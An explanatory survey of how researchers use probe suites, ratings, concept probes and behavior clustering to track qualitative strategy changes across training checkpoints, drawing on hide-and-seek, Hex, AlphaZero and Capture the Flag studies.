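# Behavioral probe suites for tracking qualitative change across training checkpoints

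## Checkpoints, aggregate scores and probe suites

A probe suite is a fixed set of tests, chosen by people, that researchers run on a learning system at several points in its training to find out what it can do and when that changed. The main examples come from programs that learn to play games, and some later ones come from language models. In both, the score that training raises can increase steadily while the behavior that produces it changes qualitatively.

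### Training, self-play and checkpoints

Most of these programs learn by reinforcement learning, which is learning by trial and error. The program, called an agent, observes a situation, takes an action and sometimes receives a reward, a number such as +1 for a win or −1 for a loss. Training then makes the actions that led to reward more likely. *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning in games, contrasts this with supervised learning, where the program learns from existing examples labeled with the right answers. A reinforcement learner generates its own examples by acting, so it has to try actions that do not yet look best. Under one simple rule that Plaat describes, the agent takes the action with the best record 90% of the time and finds new strategies by taking a random other action the remaining 10%.

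In a two-player game the agent also needs an opponent, which in self-play is a copy or an earlier version of the agent. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes a simple form of this loop in AlphaZero, a program from Google's laboratory DeepMind that learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi. AlphaZero starts with random parameters, the numbers inside a neural network that determine how it responds to any position. It chooses moves for both players with the help of a search through possible continuations. After the game, training moves the network's predicted result closer to the actual result and its preferred moves closer to those the search favored. The updated network plays the next games, so the opponent improves about as fast as the agent.

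A checkpoint is a copy of an agent's parameters saved at one point in training. Because the parameters determine the agent's behavior, the copy preserves the agent as it was at that point. AlphaZero trained for 700,000 steps, each a small adjustment of the parameters, and a checkpoint from any step is a complete player with the strength it had then. Researchers can load it months later and test it against any opponent or in any situation, including ones nobody had in mind during training.

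### Averages and ratings

An aggregate score is a single number averaged over many games or tasks, such as mean reward or a rating. It can reveal little about how an agent behaves, as an invented example shows. Suppose an agent has a fixed amount of time to gather up to 100 apples in an orchard, and it averages 30, 40, 50, 60 and 70 apples at five successive checkpoints. At the first two checkpoints it only picks up fallen apples. At the third it tries a ladder in one game out of ten, and gets 50 apples with or without it. At the fourth it uses the ladder in nine games out of ten, getting 61 apples with it and 51 without, for an average of 0.9 × 61 + 0.1 × 51 = 60. At the fifth it uses only the ladder.

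The agent replaced its strategy almost completely between the third and fourth checkpoints, but its average score rose by ten, the same as between other checkpoints. This is because a learner tends to switch when the new strategy starts to score as well as the old one, so the switch itself doesn't change the average. The average would jump only if the new strategy were already much better when the agent first found it.

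The average score is even less informative in self-play, where an agent playing a copy of itself scores 50% at every checkpoint, however skilled it is. In *Emergent Tool Use from Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) trained agents to play hide-and-seek, with one team's reward being the other team's loss. They point out that reward in this game doesn't show whether the two teams are improving in step or have stopped improving. A new strategy also doesn't always raise the reward of the team that discovers it. The hiders' reward kept falling even after they had learned their last defense.

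Ratings repair part of this. The Elo system, which the physicist Arpad Elo devised for chess players, gives every player a number, and the difference between two numbers predicts the result of a match:

expected score of A against B = 1 / (1 + 10^((rating of B − rating of A) / 400))

Researchers can let checkpoints play one another and fit Elo ratings to the results. Equal ratings predict an even match, a lead of 100 points predicts a score of 64%, and a lead of 200 predicts 76%. These predictions depend only on the difference between ratings, so adding 1,000 points to every rating changes none of them. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021), a study of agents for the board game Hex, fixes the scale by giving a rating of zero to a program that plays perfectly on small boards.

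A rising rating is good evidence that a later checkpoint beats earlier ones, but it doesn't show how the agent improved. If two agents each gain 100 points, one by making fewer mistakes in its old plan and the other by switching to a new plan, both score 64% against their former selves, and the rating formula uses only that score. Baker and colleagues object that Elo and similar ratings do not separate new adaptations from improvements in skills the agent already had.

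The formula also assumes that skill lies along a single line. Rock-paper-scissors breaks this assumption, since each option beats one and loses to another. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (2018) states the exact condition in terms of the rating difference that would produce each win rate. Elo ratings can reproduce all the win rates if and only if, for every three players, the difference from A to B plus the difference from B to C equals the difference from A to C. The condition can fail even without such a cycle. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) has an example in which A beats B 55% of the time, B beats C 52% of the time and A beats C 90% of the time. The first two results imply leads of about 35 and 14 points, 49 together, which predicts that A beats C 57% of the time. The true 90% would need a lead of about 382. This matters for a series of checkpoints because a new strategy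 may do very well against the current opponent and badly against one from long ago, and a single rating cannot show both.

In real training runs, too, play can change in ways that the rating curve doesn't reveal. AlphaGo Zero, the Go program that preceded AlphaZero, also learned entirely from self-play. Plaat reports that its learning "progressed smoothly" throughout, but its choice of joseki, the standard sequences of moves in the corners of the board, changed several times. According to *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (2017), it preferred a weak corner move after 10 hours. After 47 hours it most often played a sequence that is also common among human professionals, and later it came to prefer a new variation. A DeepMind spokesperson told Scientific American that some of the corner sequences it ended up preferring were previously unknown. This is a modest example, since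 corner sequences are only one part of a strategy.

### The probe-by-checkpoint table

A probe suite replaces the single curve with a table that has one row per probe and one column per checkpoint. The table for the orchard agent might look like this, with invented scores given as percentages of the best possible result.

| | Checkpoint 1 | Checkpoint 2 | Checkpoint 3 | Checkpoint 4 | Checkpoint 5 |
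|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average in training, for comparison | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 70 |
| Fallen apples only, no ladder | 30 | 40 | 50 | 51 | 34 |
| High apples only, ladder behind a hedge | 0 | 0 | 12 | 74 | 90 |
| Return to the gate after a long walk | 21 | 19 | 22 | 20 | 21 |

The ladder row rises from 12 to 74 between checkpoints 3 and 4, a change that is not visible in the average. This shows only that the later checkpoint does better on this test. The agent may have learned a new strategy, become quicker at one it already had, or found a way through the hedge that the designers overlooked. Someone has to watch the games to know which.

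A falling row is harder to interpret. When the score for fallen apples drops from 51 to 34, the agent may have lost the skill, or it may be spending its time looking for a ladder that is not there. The flat row at the bottom could mean that training does nothing for memory, or that the test is too hard to show a modest gain. A row at 0 or 100 can move in only one direction, whatever happens to the agent. Scores also vary by chance between batches of games and between training runs, so deciding how large a change must be to count requires statistics.

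The spacing of the columns limits what the table can show. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021) follows a run of a million training steps, in which the opening move e4 (the king's pawn advances two squares) went from one option among many to an established choice within about 10,000 steps. Twenty evenly spaced checkpoints would lie 50,000 steps apart, so the change could fall between two of them. The table would still show the difference between before and after, but it would not show a strategy that appeared and disappeared between two checkpoints.

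Baker and colleagues built a table of this form, with five tests as rows. They sorted the tests by whether the ability improved with training, appeared in particular phases and then faded, or had no relation to progress in the game. The six columns were phases of strategy that they had already recognized by other means, so the table can describe those phases but could not have been used to discover them.

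### Four kinds of probe

The entries in such a table can come from quite different procedures, and the meaning of a number depends on which procedure produced it.

A held-out probe task is a small game that designers make by hand, keep out of training and intend to call for one identifiable skill. The checkpoint plays it with frozen parameters. If the task were used in training, a rising score could reflect practice on the test itself. Running the task takes only some games, so most of the effort goes into the design. The designer has to rule out every way of succeeding without the skill and present the task in a form the agent can process. A good score shows what the agent can do without further training, but a bad score could mean either that the agent lacks the skill or that it failed because the setting was unfamiliar. Baker and colleagues ran a looser test of this sort. They put hide-and-seek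 agents trained with one to three hiders into games with four to six, without further training, and the hiders' reward declined only gradually. This test measures how well the whole strategy generalizes rather than any single skill.

A transfer test continues training a checkpoint on a new task and measures how fast it learns and how well it finally performs, compared with a network that starts from random parameters. A checkpoint that fails a task at first may still learn it in a fraction of the usual time, which a transfer test detects and a held-out task does not. But a transfer test measures little of what the agent does now. Baker and colleagues even replaced the network's final layer before each test, so they were no longer testing quite the same agent that had played hide-and-seek. The method also takes a lot of compute, since each combination of phase and test needs its own training.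 Six phases, five tests and three repetitions require 90 training runs, not counting the comparison runs.

Concept probes examine a network's internal activations rather than the agent's play. *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* (Lovering, Forde and colleagues, 2022) applied them to AlphaZero agents for Hex, a game in which two players take turns filling cells until one has a chain across the board. A basic concept in Hex is the bridge, two pieces with two empty cells between them, placed so that if the opponent takes one cell, the owner can connect by taking the other. For each concept, the researchers generated 2,500 boards, some with the concept and some without, and trained a linear classifier to detect the concept from the network's activations on each board. High accuracy alone proves little, because a classifier can pick up patterns unrelated to what the agent has learned about the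 game. The researchers therefore repeated the procedure on boards whose cells they had scrambled in a consistent way, and counted only the accuracy above that baseline. The method requires labeled examples and access to the network's activations, and it shows only that information is present, which may play no part in the agent's moves.

Behavioral tests address that gap by putting the agent in a situation where it will act differently depending on whether it can use the concept. Lovering and colleagues built 100 boards per concept. For the bridge, they arranged the pieces so that the game depended on it: when white takes one of the two cells, black wins by taking the other and loses otherwise. If the agent fails, it cannot use the concept in that position. Success shows that it can when the game depends on it, though a cruder rule, such as blocking any chain that is about to win, might give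 the same move. Behavioral tests overlap with held-out tasks, but the Hex tests are positions in the game the agent trained on, with a known right answer, whereas a held-out task is usually a separate small game that the designers score by its outcome. The Hex study needed little computation, about 24 hours on graphics processors for all the experiments, including probes and tests at 21 checkpoints. The harder requirement is expertise, because somebody has to know which concepts matter in Hex and what a player who has them would do.

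### Strategies outside the list

Lovering and colleagues note that probes and behavioral tests apply only to known concepts, which often take an expert to define. Held-out tasks and transfer tests have a similar limit, since someone had to think of every row in the table.

Suppose that with more training the orchard agent learns to ram the ladder against the trunks so that the apples fall. Its score for high apples goes up, and anyone who reads that score as a measure of climbing skill will be wrong. Or suppose it finds a gap in the wall and takes apples from the next orchard. The test orchards have no gap, so the scores may not change. Agents do learn unexpected strategies in practice. Baker and colleagues believed they had seen the last stage of hide-and-seek when the hiders learned to lock the ramps away, and were surprised when the seekers later learned to ride on top of boxes. A designer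 who thinks agents have no new strategies left to learn has no reason to test for them. Only actual training runs can show how, if at all, the scores on a fixed list of tests change when an agent does something the list doesn't cover.

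## Hide-and-seek: transfer tests across six phases of strategy

In September 2019, Baker and colleagues at OpenAI published a study of hide-and-seek agents that twice learned strategies their designers had not planned for. The researchers ran a fixed set of tests on agents from every phase of training, so the agents' behavior can be compared directly with their test results.

### The game and its phases

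Two teams of one to three agents play in a simulated arena with walls, movable boxes and ramps. An agent can move, grab and drag an object, or lock an object in place so that only its own team can unlock it. Agents receive the positions and other properties of the agents and objects in their line of sight, rather than images. A game lasts 240 steps. For the first 96, the seekers cannot move, which gives the hiders time to prepare, and no one receives any reward. At each later step, every hider gets +1 if no seeker can see any hider and −1 otherwise, and the seekers get the opposite. Agents also lose reward for straying too far from the play area. They get no reward for touching boxes or ramps, so they have a reason to use them only if it helps them hide or seek.

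Baker and colleagues distinguish six phases of strategy. They give the timing of the first five in episodes (games played). The figure for the sixth comes from Quanta Magazine's *Playing Hide-and-Seek, Machines Invent New Tools* (2019).

| Phase | Strategy | Team that learns it | Appears after about |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Running and chasing | Both | the start |
| 2 | Fort building | Hiders | 25 million episodes |
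| 3 | Ramp use | Seekers | 100 million |
| 4 | Ramp defense | Hiders | 110 million |
| 5 | Box surfing | Seekers | 380 million |
| 6 | Surf defense | Hiders | 458 million |

In the second phase, the hiders push boxes together or against walls and lock them to build a closed shelter around themselves. The seekers respond by dragging a ramp to the shelter, climbing it and jumping in. After only 10 million more episodes, the hiders learn to use the preparation time to drag the ramps to the edge of the arena and lock them there.

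This seemed to leave the seekers without any tool. For the next 270 million episodes, ramp defense looked like the last stage, as the researchers believed it was. That is more than twice as long as the agents had needed to learn the first four strategies. Then the seekers began to drag a box to a locked ramp, climb the ramp, step onto the box and ride it to the shelter. Agents can't climb a box without a ramp, but they can still climb a locked ramp. They can ride the box because the simulator lets them push themselves along even when they are not standing on the ground, and if they grip the box beneath them while doing so, it moves too. The hiders eventually learned to lock all the boxes before building their shelter.

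Quanta Magazine reports that the first four strategies, unlike box surfing, did not surprise the team. OpenAI's post about the work described some of the strategies as ones "we did not know our environment supported." A designer can know that the rules allow a strategy without expecting agents to use it. Here the designers did not know that an agent could ride a box, so they could hardly have written a test for it without first finding the quirk in their simulator.

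Twenty evenly spaced checkpoints over 458 million episodes could all miss the 10 million in which seekers used ramps and hiders had no defense against them. A checkpoint schedule based on one run may also not suit a run with different training settings. OpenAI reports that runs with smaller batches, meaning less experience per parameter update, never reached ramp defense in the number of episodes allowed.

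### Reward and object counts

The most obvious instrument is the reward, and a short calculation shows how little it can reveal here. Suppose that all hiders are out of sight for a share p of the 144 steps that count. Leaving penalties aside, each hider then earns

144 × p − 144 × (1 − p) = 144 × (2p − 1)

If p is 0.6, the total is 28.8. Hiders can get this total by running well or by sitting in a fort that seekers enter two times out of five. The formula also explains Baker and colleagues' objection to reward, since p does not change when both teams improve equally.

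Omidshafiei, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond Rewards*, cite hide-and-seek as a case in which behavior changes substantially under a smooth reward curve. In their own simpler example, three agents start at the center of a map and earn reward by climbing any of three hills. From 50 independent training runs, they picked two that ended with similar total rewards, although the agents had settled on different hills.

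Baker and colleagues also tracked what agents did to objects, such as how far they moved boxes and ramps. These statistics reflect strategy more directly than reward does. For example, someone who expects ramp defense can count how many ramps the hiders lock before the seekers start to move. But the researchers consider these statistics ambiguous too. They tracked the absolute distance that objects traveled, not the direction, so a box that a hider drags into a doorway can add as much to the total as one that it drags away. They also expect that designing enough good statistics will become difficult and laborious as environments grow.

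Box surfing, the most striking strategy of the run, illustrates the problem because it came with only a "slight increase" in box movement. Seekers move boxes when they ride them, but agents had already been moving boxes for hundreds of millions of episodes, and total movement does not show whether an agent was riding. A researcher who saw only that curve would have had little reason to look closer. The share of time that seekers spend off the ground while gripping a box would probably have shown the change immediately, but researchers would be unlikely to think of measuring it before seeing an agent surf.

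A high count of box movements can also mislead, because an agent can move boxes a great deal without building anything. The researchers trained some agents without an opponent, rewarding them for reaching states they had rarely visited. In one version, the state consisted only of the boxes' positions, so the agents were rewarded for moving boxes to new places. According to OpenAI, agents trained this way moved objects in a seemingly undirected fashion, whereas the hide-and-seek agents built shelters.

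### The five transfer tests

Because of these objections, Baker and colleagues proposed a third instrument, a suite of "intelligence tests." The tests use the same kinds of objects, actions and observations as the game, so an agent can attempt them without learning a new interface. None of them is a game of hide-and-seek, although the hand-made test tasks in XLand, a later DeepMind project, include one. OpenAI describes the tests as targeting "capabilities we believe agents may eventually acquire," so the choice of tests depended on a forecast of what training would produce.

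Three of the tests concern cognition and memory. In Object Counting, the agent stands still and watches six boxes, each of which moves left or right until a wall hides it. The agent then has to keep reporting how many went to each side for many steps after the last box disappears. This was meant to test object permanence, the understanding that things continue to exist when out of sight. In Lock and Return, the agent has to search six connected rooms for a box, lock it and go back to where it started, which requires remembering the starting point while doing something else.

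In Sequential Lock, four boxes stand in three rooms without doors, and the agent has to lock them in an order that it is not told. A box can be locked only when its turn comes, so the agent has to find the order by trial and error and remember which boxes it has visited. It also has to use the ramp in each room to get over the walls. This is the only one of the five tests that requires climbing ramps, which seekers learned to do in the third phase.

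The other two tests concern manipulation. In Construction from Blueprint, the agent is in an open room with eight boxes and has to put one on each of one to four marked sites. In Shelter Construction, it has three long boxes and five cubic ones and has to build a shelter around a fixed cylinder.

Four of the five tests are transfer tests, in which the network gets a new last layer. Object Counting is closer to a concept probe, since the researchers froze the agent's parameters and trained only a small classifier to predict the answer from the network's memory.

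The researchers compared the hide-and-seek agent with a network that started from random parameters and with an agent pretrained with the reward for rarely visited states. The comparison with the pretrained agent tests whether hide-and-seek teaches more than undirected exploration does. For Object Counting, the random baseline was a frozen random network with a trained classifier on top. The researchers ran everything three times, each with a different random seed.

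The hide-and-seek agent learned faster and reached a higher final reward than both baselines on Lock and Return, Sequential Lock and Construction from Blueprint, though Baker and colleagues call the advantage slight. On Object Counting, it did slightly worse than the agent that had only explored. On Shelter Construction, it reached the same final reward as a network starting from random parameters but took slightly longer.

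The last result is the hardest to reconcile with the agents' behavior in the game. The hiders had been building shelters since about the 25 millionth episode, and by the end, before building them, they locked away everything the seekers could use against them. Yet this experience gave them no advantage in learning to build a shelter in the test. With differences this small and only three repetitions, the order of the agents on any single test could be partly due to chance, but a large advantage in shelter building would still have been visible.

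### The tests phase by phase

In an appendix table, Baker and colleagues report how a policy from each phase performed on all five tests. On Lock and Return, the phase 6 policy performed 20% better than the phase 1 policy, which the researchers take as a sign that the agents' memory improves during training. Neither the reward nor the object counts could provide this information, because both describe what agents do in the game, where memory is only indirectly visible. But we cannot tell from this gain which strategies the agents learned, since an agent that only became better at finding its way around the arena could show the same increase.

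Agents did best on Object Counting in phase 1, when they only ran and chased, and the later policies lost the ability. This may be because a seeker chasing hiders benefits from keeping track of those who disappear behind walls, while a seeker facing a closed fort has less use for that. The tests can't confirm this explanation. Testing only the finished agent would be misleading, because its mediocre result could suggest that hide-and-seek never taught the ability.

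The results on the two manipulation tests did not follow the phases, although the agents' handling of objects changed most between them. This is less surprising for the last three phases, because by phase 3 the agents had learned to drag, lock and climb. Those phases differ mostly in how the agents use these skills, for instance whether the hiders first lock only the ramps or the boxes too, so a good test of handling boxes could stay flat through them. But its scores should rise between phase 1, when the agents use no tools, and phase 2, when they build forts. If they don't, the test is not measuring the skill that people see in the games.

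### Why the manipulation tests failed to register tool use

Baker and colleagues think that the agents learn entangled skills, which are difficult to adapt to a new task. On this account, a hider's ability to place a box accurately is tied to the layout of the arena, the position of its teammates and the threat of the seekers, and further training cannot easily separate it from them. The researchers also conjecture that the hide-and-seek agent did well on three tests because it could reuse features, its internal ways of representing objects and places, while the other tests would have required it to reuse skills. OpenAI's post says the team knows the agent has the skill "from viewing its behavior" in the game, which is a different kind of evidence from the transfer tests.

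The explanation is plausible, but the tests do not establish it. The hide-and-seek agent beat both baselines on Construction from Blueprint, which requires placing boxes exactly, so the tasks do not divide between reusing features and reusing skills as one would expect. Igor Mordatch, a member of the team, told Quanta Magazine that the behavior looked humanlike, but that it wasn't clear whether the agents organize their knowledge as people do.

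The tests may also have measured something the agents had never learned. In hide-and-seek, a hider builds a shelter around itself, often using existing walls, and its teammates can help. In Shelter Construction, a single agent has to surround a cylinder. Construction from Blueprint requires placing boxes on marked sites, which hide-and-seek does not have. A hider that is excellent at closing off a space from inside may be no better than a beginner at enclosing a cylinder from outside. If so, nothing is wrong with the agents' representation of the skill, and a test more like the game would have detected their ability to build forts.

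The test procedure may also have contributed. The last layer of the network turns its internal features into actions, so replacing it removes much of what the agent knew about when to grab and lock, even if the features survive. Forgetting during further training is another possible cause. In *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem*, Wołczyk, Cupiał and colleagues (2024) found that an agent trained further on a new task often loses abilities it had at the start. Early on, it visits only some of the task's situations, and while it learns from those, its behavior in the others deteriorates. In the video game NetHack, standard methods for preserving old knowledge raised the score from about 5,000 points, the previous best for a neural network, to over 10,000.

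Something similar could have happened to the hide-and-seek agents. An agent that begins Shelter Construction with a new last layer will at first move roughly at random and rarely have a box next to the cylinder. By the time it gets a box there, training may have overwritten the features that would have helped. The parallel is not exact, because Wołczyk and colleagues study agents that start out behaving well in the neglected situations, and an agent with a new last layer does not.

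Experiments could separate these explanations. Researchers could freeze a fort-building agent and test it on a series of tasks that differ from the game in one respect at a time, first without opponents, then without teammates, then with an object to protect in place of the agent. If performance collapsed at the first small change, that would suggest entanglement. If it held up until the task was substantially different, the original tests were probably too far from the game. To check for forgetting, researchers could repeat the transfer tests with the methods that worked in NetHack.

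The transfer tests are more useful for judging the agents than for tracking their strategies. Marc Toussaint, a computer scientist at the University of Stuttgart, asked in Quanta Magazine whether work like this aims to produce agents for one niche or agents that can solve problems they have never encountered. The transfer tests measure the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. An agent may fail them because its skills do not generalize, which would be a correct and important finding. But a new strategy can take over the game without generalizing, and the tests would not detect it.

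### A variant with food, and a method without labels

Baker and colleagues also trained agents on a variant of the game in which the hiders had food to protect. They expected the hiders to build a large fort, but the hiders trapped the seekers in a corner instead. Like box surfing, this strategy was unexpected, but it did not depend on a quirk of the simulator. The designers knew that boxes could close off a space, but had imagined the hiders on the inside.

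This strategy would be hard to recognize with the instruments described above. Agents that confine their opponents and agents that build a large fort both drag boxes and can use locks, so the object counts might look very similar. Scores on a test like Shelter Construction could even improve, because walling in a seeker resembles walling in a cylinder, and a researcher would then mistake the result for progress in fort building. A person watching the game would immediately see whether the agents had enclosed themselves or their opponents.

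People identified the phases by inspecting the games, and Omidshafiei and colleagues tested whether a program could recover them without being told what to look for. Their method trains a neural network to compress each recorded game into a few numbers from which it can reconstruct the agents' actions. Games in which the agents act alike end up close together and form clusters. The network doesn't need the rewards or access to the agents' parameters.

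OpenAI had published some of its hide-and-seek policies along with human descriptions of their behavior. Omidshafiei and colleagues took the four policies for running and chasing, fort building, ramp use and ramp defense, recorded 100 games of each with two hiders and two seekers, and shuffled the 400 games together. The method's clusters corresponded well to the human labels. The method placed ramp defense slightly closer to fort building than to ramp use, even though ramp use comes between them in training. The researchers suggest that this could be because the seekers can't easily find the hiders during either fort building or ramp defense.

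This is encouraging, but the task was easier than it would be during training. People had already selected four policies because they behaved differently, and box surfing was not among them. A program that looks for new strategies as they arise would have to handle hundreds of checkpoints between the phases, and would need a rule for when a cluster is different enough to examine. A person would still have to look at the games in a new cluster to work out what the agents are doing.

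### A repetition with a pretrained agent

*AgentGarten* (Chi, Miao and colleagues, October 2026) returned to hide-and-seek with a pretrained model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, instead of networks trained from random parameters. The model had already learned a great deal about objects and tools from text and images. One hider prepares the scene, then one seeker takes over. Each sees the arena only through first-person pictures, which a video model generates from the geometry of the simulation, and acts by writing short Python programs.

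The model's parameters do not change between games, so this run has no checkpoints in the sense used here. Instead, each role has a playbook of short written lessons, which starts empty. After every round of five games, the agent reviews its programs and the pictures it saw, identifies its failures and adds new lessons, which the players in the next round receive.

The hiders built a shelter out of panels by round 4, within the first 20 games, and the seekers used a ramp to cross a wall by round 10, within the first 50. Chi and colleagues compare these results with the 25 million and 100 million episodes of the 2019 study, but they warn against reading the comparison as a ratio of efficiency, because their agents started with general knowledge and the earlier ones with none. That knowledge may include accounts of the 2019 experiment, which received wide coverage, including its use of ramps.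 In that case, the agents would only have had to work out how to carry out known strategies with the controls they had.

Chi and colleagues used a narrower method of identifying strategies than the original study. They took two milestones from the 2019 list, shelters and ramp use, and recorded the round by which each had appeared. They illustrate the behavior with three games seen from an overhead camera: a hider moves a panel to block an entrance, a seeker carries a ramp to a wall and climbs over, and another seeker falls short, moves the ramp closer and tries again. For hide-and-seek, they report no object counts, no transfer tests and no figure for how often the agents used a strategy once it had appeared. They do give a score for every round in four other simulated worlds, including one where two dogs herd sheep.

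A first appearance is weaker evidence than a phase, because a single game with a ramp can establish a first appearance, whereas a phase requires the strategy to dominate for some time. The comparison also has no entries for ramp defense, box surfing or surf defense, so a reader cannot tell from the two milestones whether the agents never tried these strategies, tried them without success, or did something in those rounds that nobody had listed.

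## Capture the Flag: a list of game facts and clusters of unlabeled behavior

Researchers identified the phases of hide-and-seek by watching games. A year before that study, Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues at DeepMind published *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (2018). They used a program to sort short stretches of play by Capture the Flag agents into groups, which people then named. They also listed facts about the game and tried to read them from the agents' networks.

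### The game and its rating curve

Capture the Flag is a mode of the first-person video game Quake III Arena. Two teams of two players each have a base with a flag. A player scores by touching the flag in the opponents' base and carrying it home while their own team's flag is in place. A tagged player drops any flag they are carrying and is sent back to their own base. The team with more captures after five minutes wins. The map changes from game to game, and each agent sees only the pixels of its own view.

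The researchers trained 30 agents together for about 450,000 games. Winning is too rare a signal to learn from, so each agent had its own reward weights for 13 events, such as picking up a flag or being tagged. Weaker agents periodically copied stronger ones, with small random changes to the copied weights, so the rewards evolved toward whatever helped win games.

*Capture the Flag* (Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2019), a post that accompanied the study's publication in *Science*, plots the agents' Elo rating during training. The rating rises steadily, passing that of the average human player after about 100,000 games and that of strong human players after about 180,000. To rate individuals in a team game, the researchers assumed that a team's strength is the sum of its members' ratings. The sum has no separate term for how well two players work together, although one of the clearest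 changes in the agents' play was in their teamwork.

### Two hundred facts about the game

The researchers wrote 40 yes-or-no questions about the state of the game, such as "Do I have the flag?" and "Did I see my teammate recently?" They asked each question at five points, from 20 frames before the present to 20 frames after it, which gave 200 facts. The game engine supplied the correct answers. For each fact, they trained a linear concept probe on 4.5 million game situations. The probe's score is the probability that it ranks a random situation where the answer is yes above a random one where it is no, so guessing gives 50%. Another DeepMind team later used linear concept probes on AlphaZero's chess network.

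They repeated this at several points in training and on an untrained network with random parameters. The untrained network is a useful control because the screen displays some of the facts, including the status of the flags, and even random parameters may pass some of that information on.

Facts about the agent's own base became readable from the network first, followed by facts about the opponents' base and picking up the flag, and later by facts about tagging and the teammate's situation. After about 45,000 games, some facts could be read only from many neurons together, but by about 200,000 games a single neuron was enough. One such neuron was active exactly when the teammate held the flag. A neuron qualified if a threshold on its activity gave the right answer more than 97% of the time. This test is demanding only for facts that are often true, because always answering no is already 97%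 accurate for a fact that is true 3% of the time.

Training on a varied population also produced richer representations than plain self-play. The classifiers scored 91% at detecting when both flags lay dropped away from their bases for the population-trained agent, compared with 70% for an agent that had played only against itself.

But these facts describe the game, not how the agent plays. An agent that waits in the opponents' base and one that only runs through it both need to know where they are and who has the flag. The questions about the future come closest to strategy, because if the answer to "Will I be in the opponent's base soon?" can be read from the network, the network contains information about what the agent will do. Even so, the answer is yes whether the agent is going there to steal the flag, wait for it or chase an opponent.

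### Thirty-two groups of two-second clips

The researchers recorded 1,000 games for each agent they analyzed. In each game, two copies of the agent played against two scripted players that come with Quake, set to the third of five skill levels. They cut the games into two-second clips of 30 steps and described each step by 56 yes-or-no features computed from the game state. These included whether the teammate was visible, what kind of room the agent was in and who held each flag.

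A neural network then compressed each clip from 1,680 values to 128, as in the method that Omidshafiei and colleagues later applied to hide-and-seek. Finally, the researchers fitted a Gaussian mixture model to 400,000 clips. This model describes the data as a fixed number of overlapping clouds, here 32. Fitting adjusts the clouds' positions, widths and sizes to match the clips as closely as possible. Each clip can then be assigned to the cloud that most probably produced it.

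The inspiration came from research on mice. *Big behavior*, a review of automated methods for studying animal behavior, describes a prominent study in which a program found recurring patterns lasting less than a second in 3D recordings of mice. Human observers then recognized behaviors such as walking, pausing and rearing in these patterns.

Jaderberg and colleagues counted how often each of the 32 groups occurred in an agent's play, which gave every agent a behavioral fingerprint. They followed three groups through training:

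- Opponent base camping, in which an agent waits in the opponents' base for their flag to reappear, emerged early.
- Teammate following became very common midway through training and then mostly disappeared.
- Home base defense became more frequent again toward the end.

The return of home defense has some independent support, since the evolved reward penalty for letting the opponents capture a flag doubled over the same period. The researchers did not test whether one change caused the other.

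### What the groups showed that the facts could not

The rise and fall of teammate following is the clearest example of a change that the list of facts could hardly show. An agent that stops following its teammate can still tell whether the teammate is in view, so that fact may remain just as readable from its network. Information tends to accumulate in a network during training, even when one behavior replaces another.

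Jaderberg and colleagues suggest that following declined because the agents learned to cooperate in a more complementary way. This is plausible, since two players who go everywhere together cannot attack and defend at the same time, but the group frequencies would look the same if the agents had simply become worse at keeping up with each other. The researchers had other evidence of teamwork. In a version of the game without opponents, on which the agents had not trained, two copies of the full agent captured 37 flags per match, compared with 23 for an agent without the part of the network that works on a slower timescale. The full agents were therefore more effective together, but finding out how they divided the work would require looking at where they went.

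The fingerprints also showed that human play was most similar to the agents' play after 200,000 games, shortly after the agents had overtaken strong human players. Over the remaining 250,000 games, the agents became stronger while their fingerprint became less human, a change that would not be visible in the rating or the list of facts.

All the fingerprints come from games against the same scripted players, so a change in the fingerprint between checkpoints can't come from a change in the opponent. But this also limits which behaviors can appear. The trained agents won practically every game against these opponents, so they might never have needed a defense that helps only against a strong attacker. Similarly, recording the hide-and-seek hiders only against beginners might have shown little of the difference that ramp defense makes.

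### Who names the groups, and how many there are

The program assigned clips to groups, and the researchers decided what the groups meant. Their names for the groups include home base camping, defensive behavior, teammate following and respawning. The first two are close enough that another observer might have merged them. Respawning is not a strategy, since it only means that a player is waiting to re-enter the game. The label "teammate following" doesn't establish that the agent intends to follow, because two agents that happen to take the same corridor to the same flag could produce the same features.

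Newer studies also automate the naming of groups. In *Semantic Feature Analysis* (2026), a study of agents built on language models, a language model labels each group from a sample of three records. In a group of 58, the label also covers 55 records that the model wasn't shown.

People also choose the number of groups. The researchers could inspect all 32 of theirs, but a smaller number might have merged following with ordinary navigation, and a larger one might have split camping into several variants. Other methods have people choose a distance instead. *Learning from the Test* (2026), a study of failures in trained agents, repeatedly merges the two most similar sets of trajectories and stops at a chosen distance. It found only three or four patterns in a simple task where a car has to climb a hill, but hundreds in the simulated walking robot Walker2D, even at the loosest of three settings.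 Hundreds of groups may describe the robot's movements accurately, but they are hard to name and follow through training.

*SaLSa*, a method for labeling animal behavior, sorts behavior into 35 to 50 groups, more than necessary, so that each is less likely to mix different behaviors. People then label the groups by hand. The method discards fragments shorter than a quarter of a second because they are hard to label, but this could also remove a brief new behavior.

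### What happens to a rare new strategy

Suppose an agent invents a strategy and uses it for ten seconds in one game out of 100. A five-minute game contains 150 clips per player, so the strategy accounts for 5 clips in 15,000, or about 133 of the 400,000 used to fit the mixture model. The average group has 12,500 clips. The model will usually fit the data better by splitting a common behavior in two than by giving these clips their own group, unless they are very different from all the others. The strategy will therefore probably end up in an existing group.

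This makes a large difference to the fingerprint. To compare fingerprints, Jaderberg and colleagues used the Hellinger distance, which is zero for identical fingerprints and one for fingerprints with no group in common:

distance² = ½ × the sum over all groups of (√share in A − √share in B)²

Suppose the strategy later grows to 1% of all clips. If it has its own group, that group goes from 0 to 1% and adds 0.005 to the squared distance. If it is absorbed into a group that already holds 20% of the clips, that group goes to 21% and adds only about 0.00006, roughly 80 times less. The measure is therefore sensitive to new behaviors only if the program puts them in their own groups.

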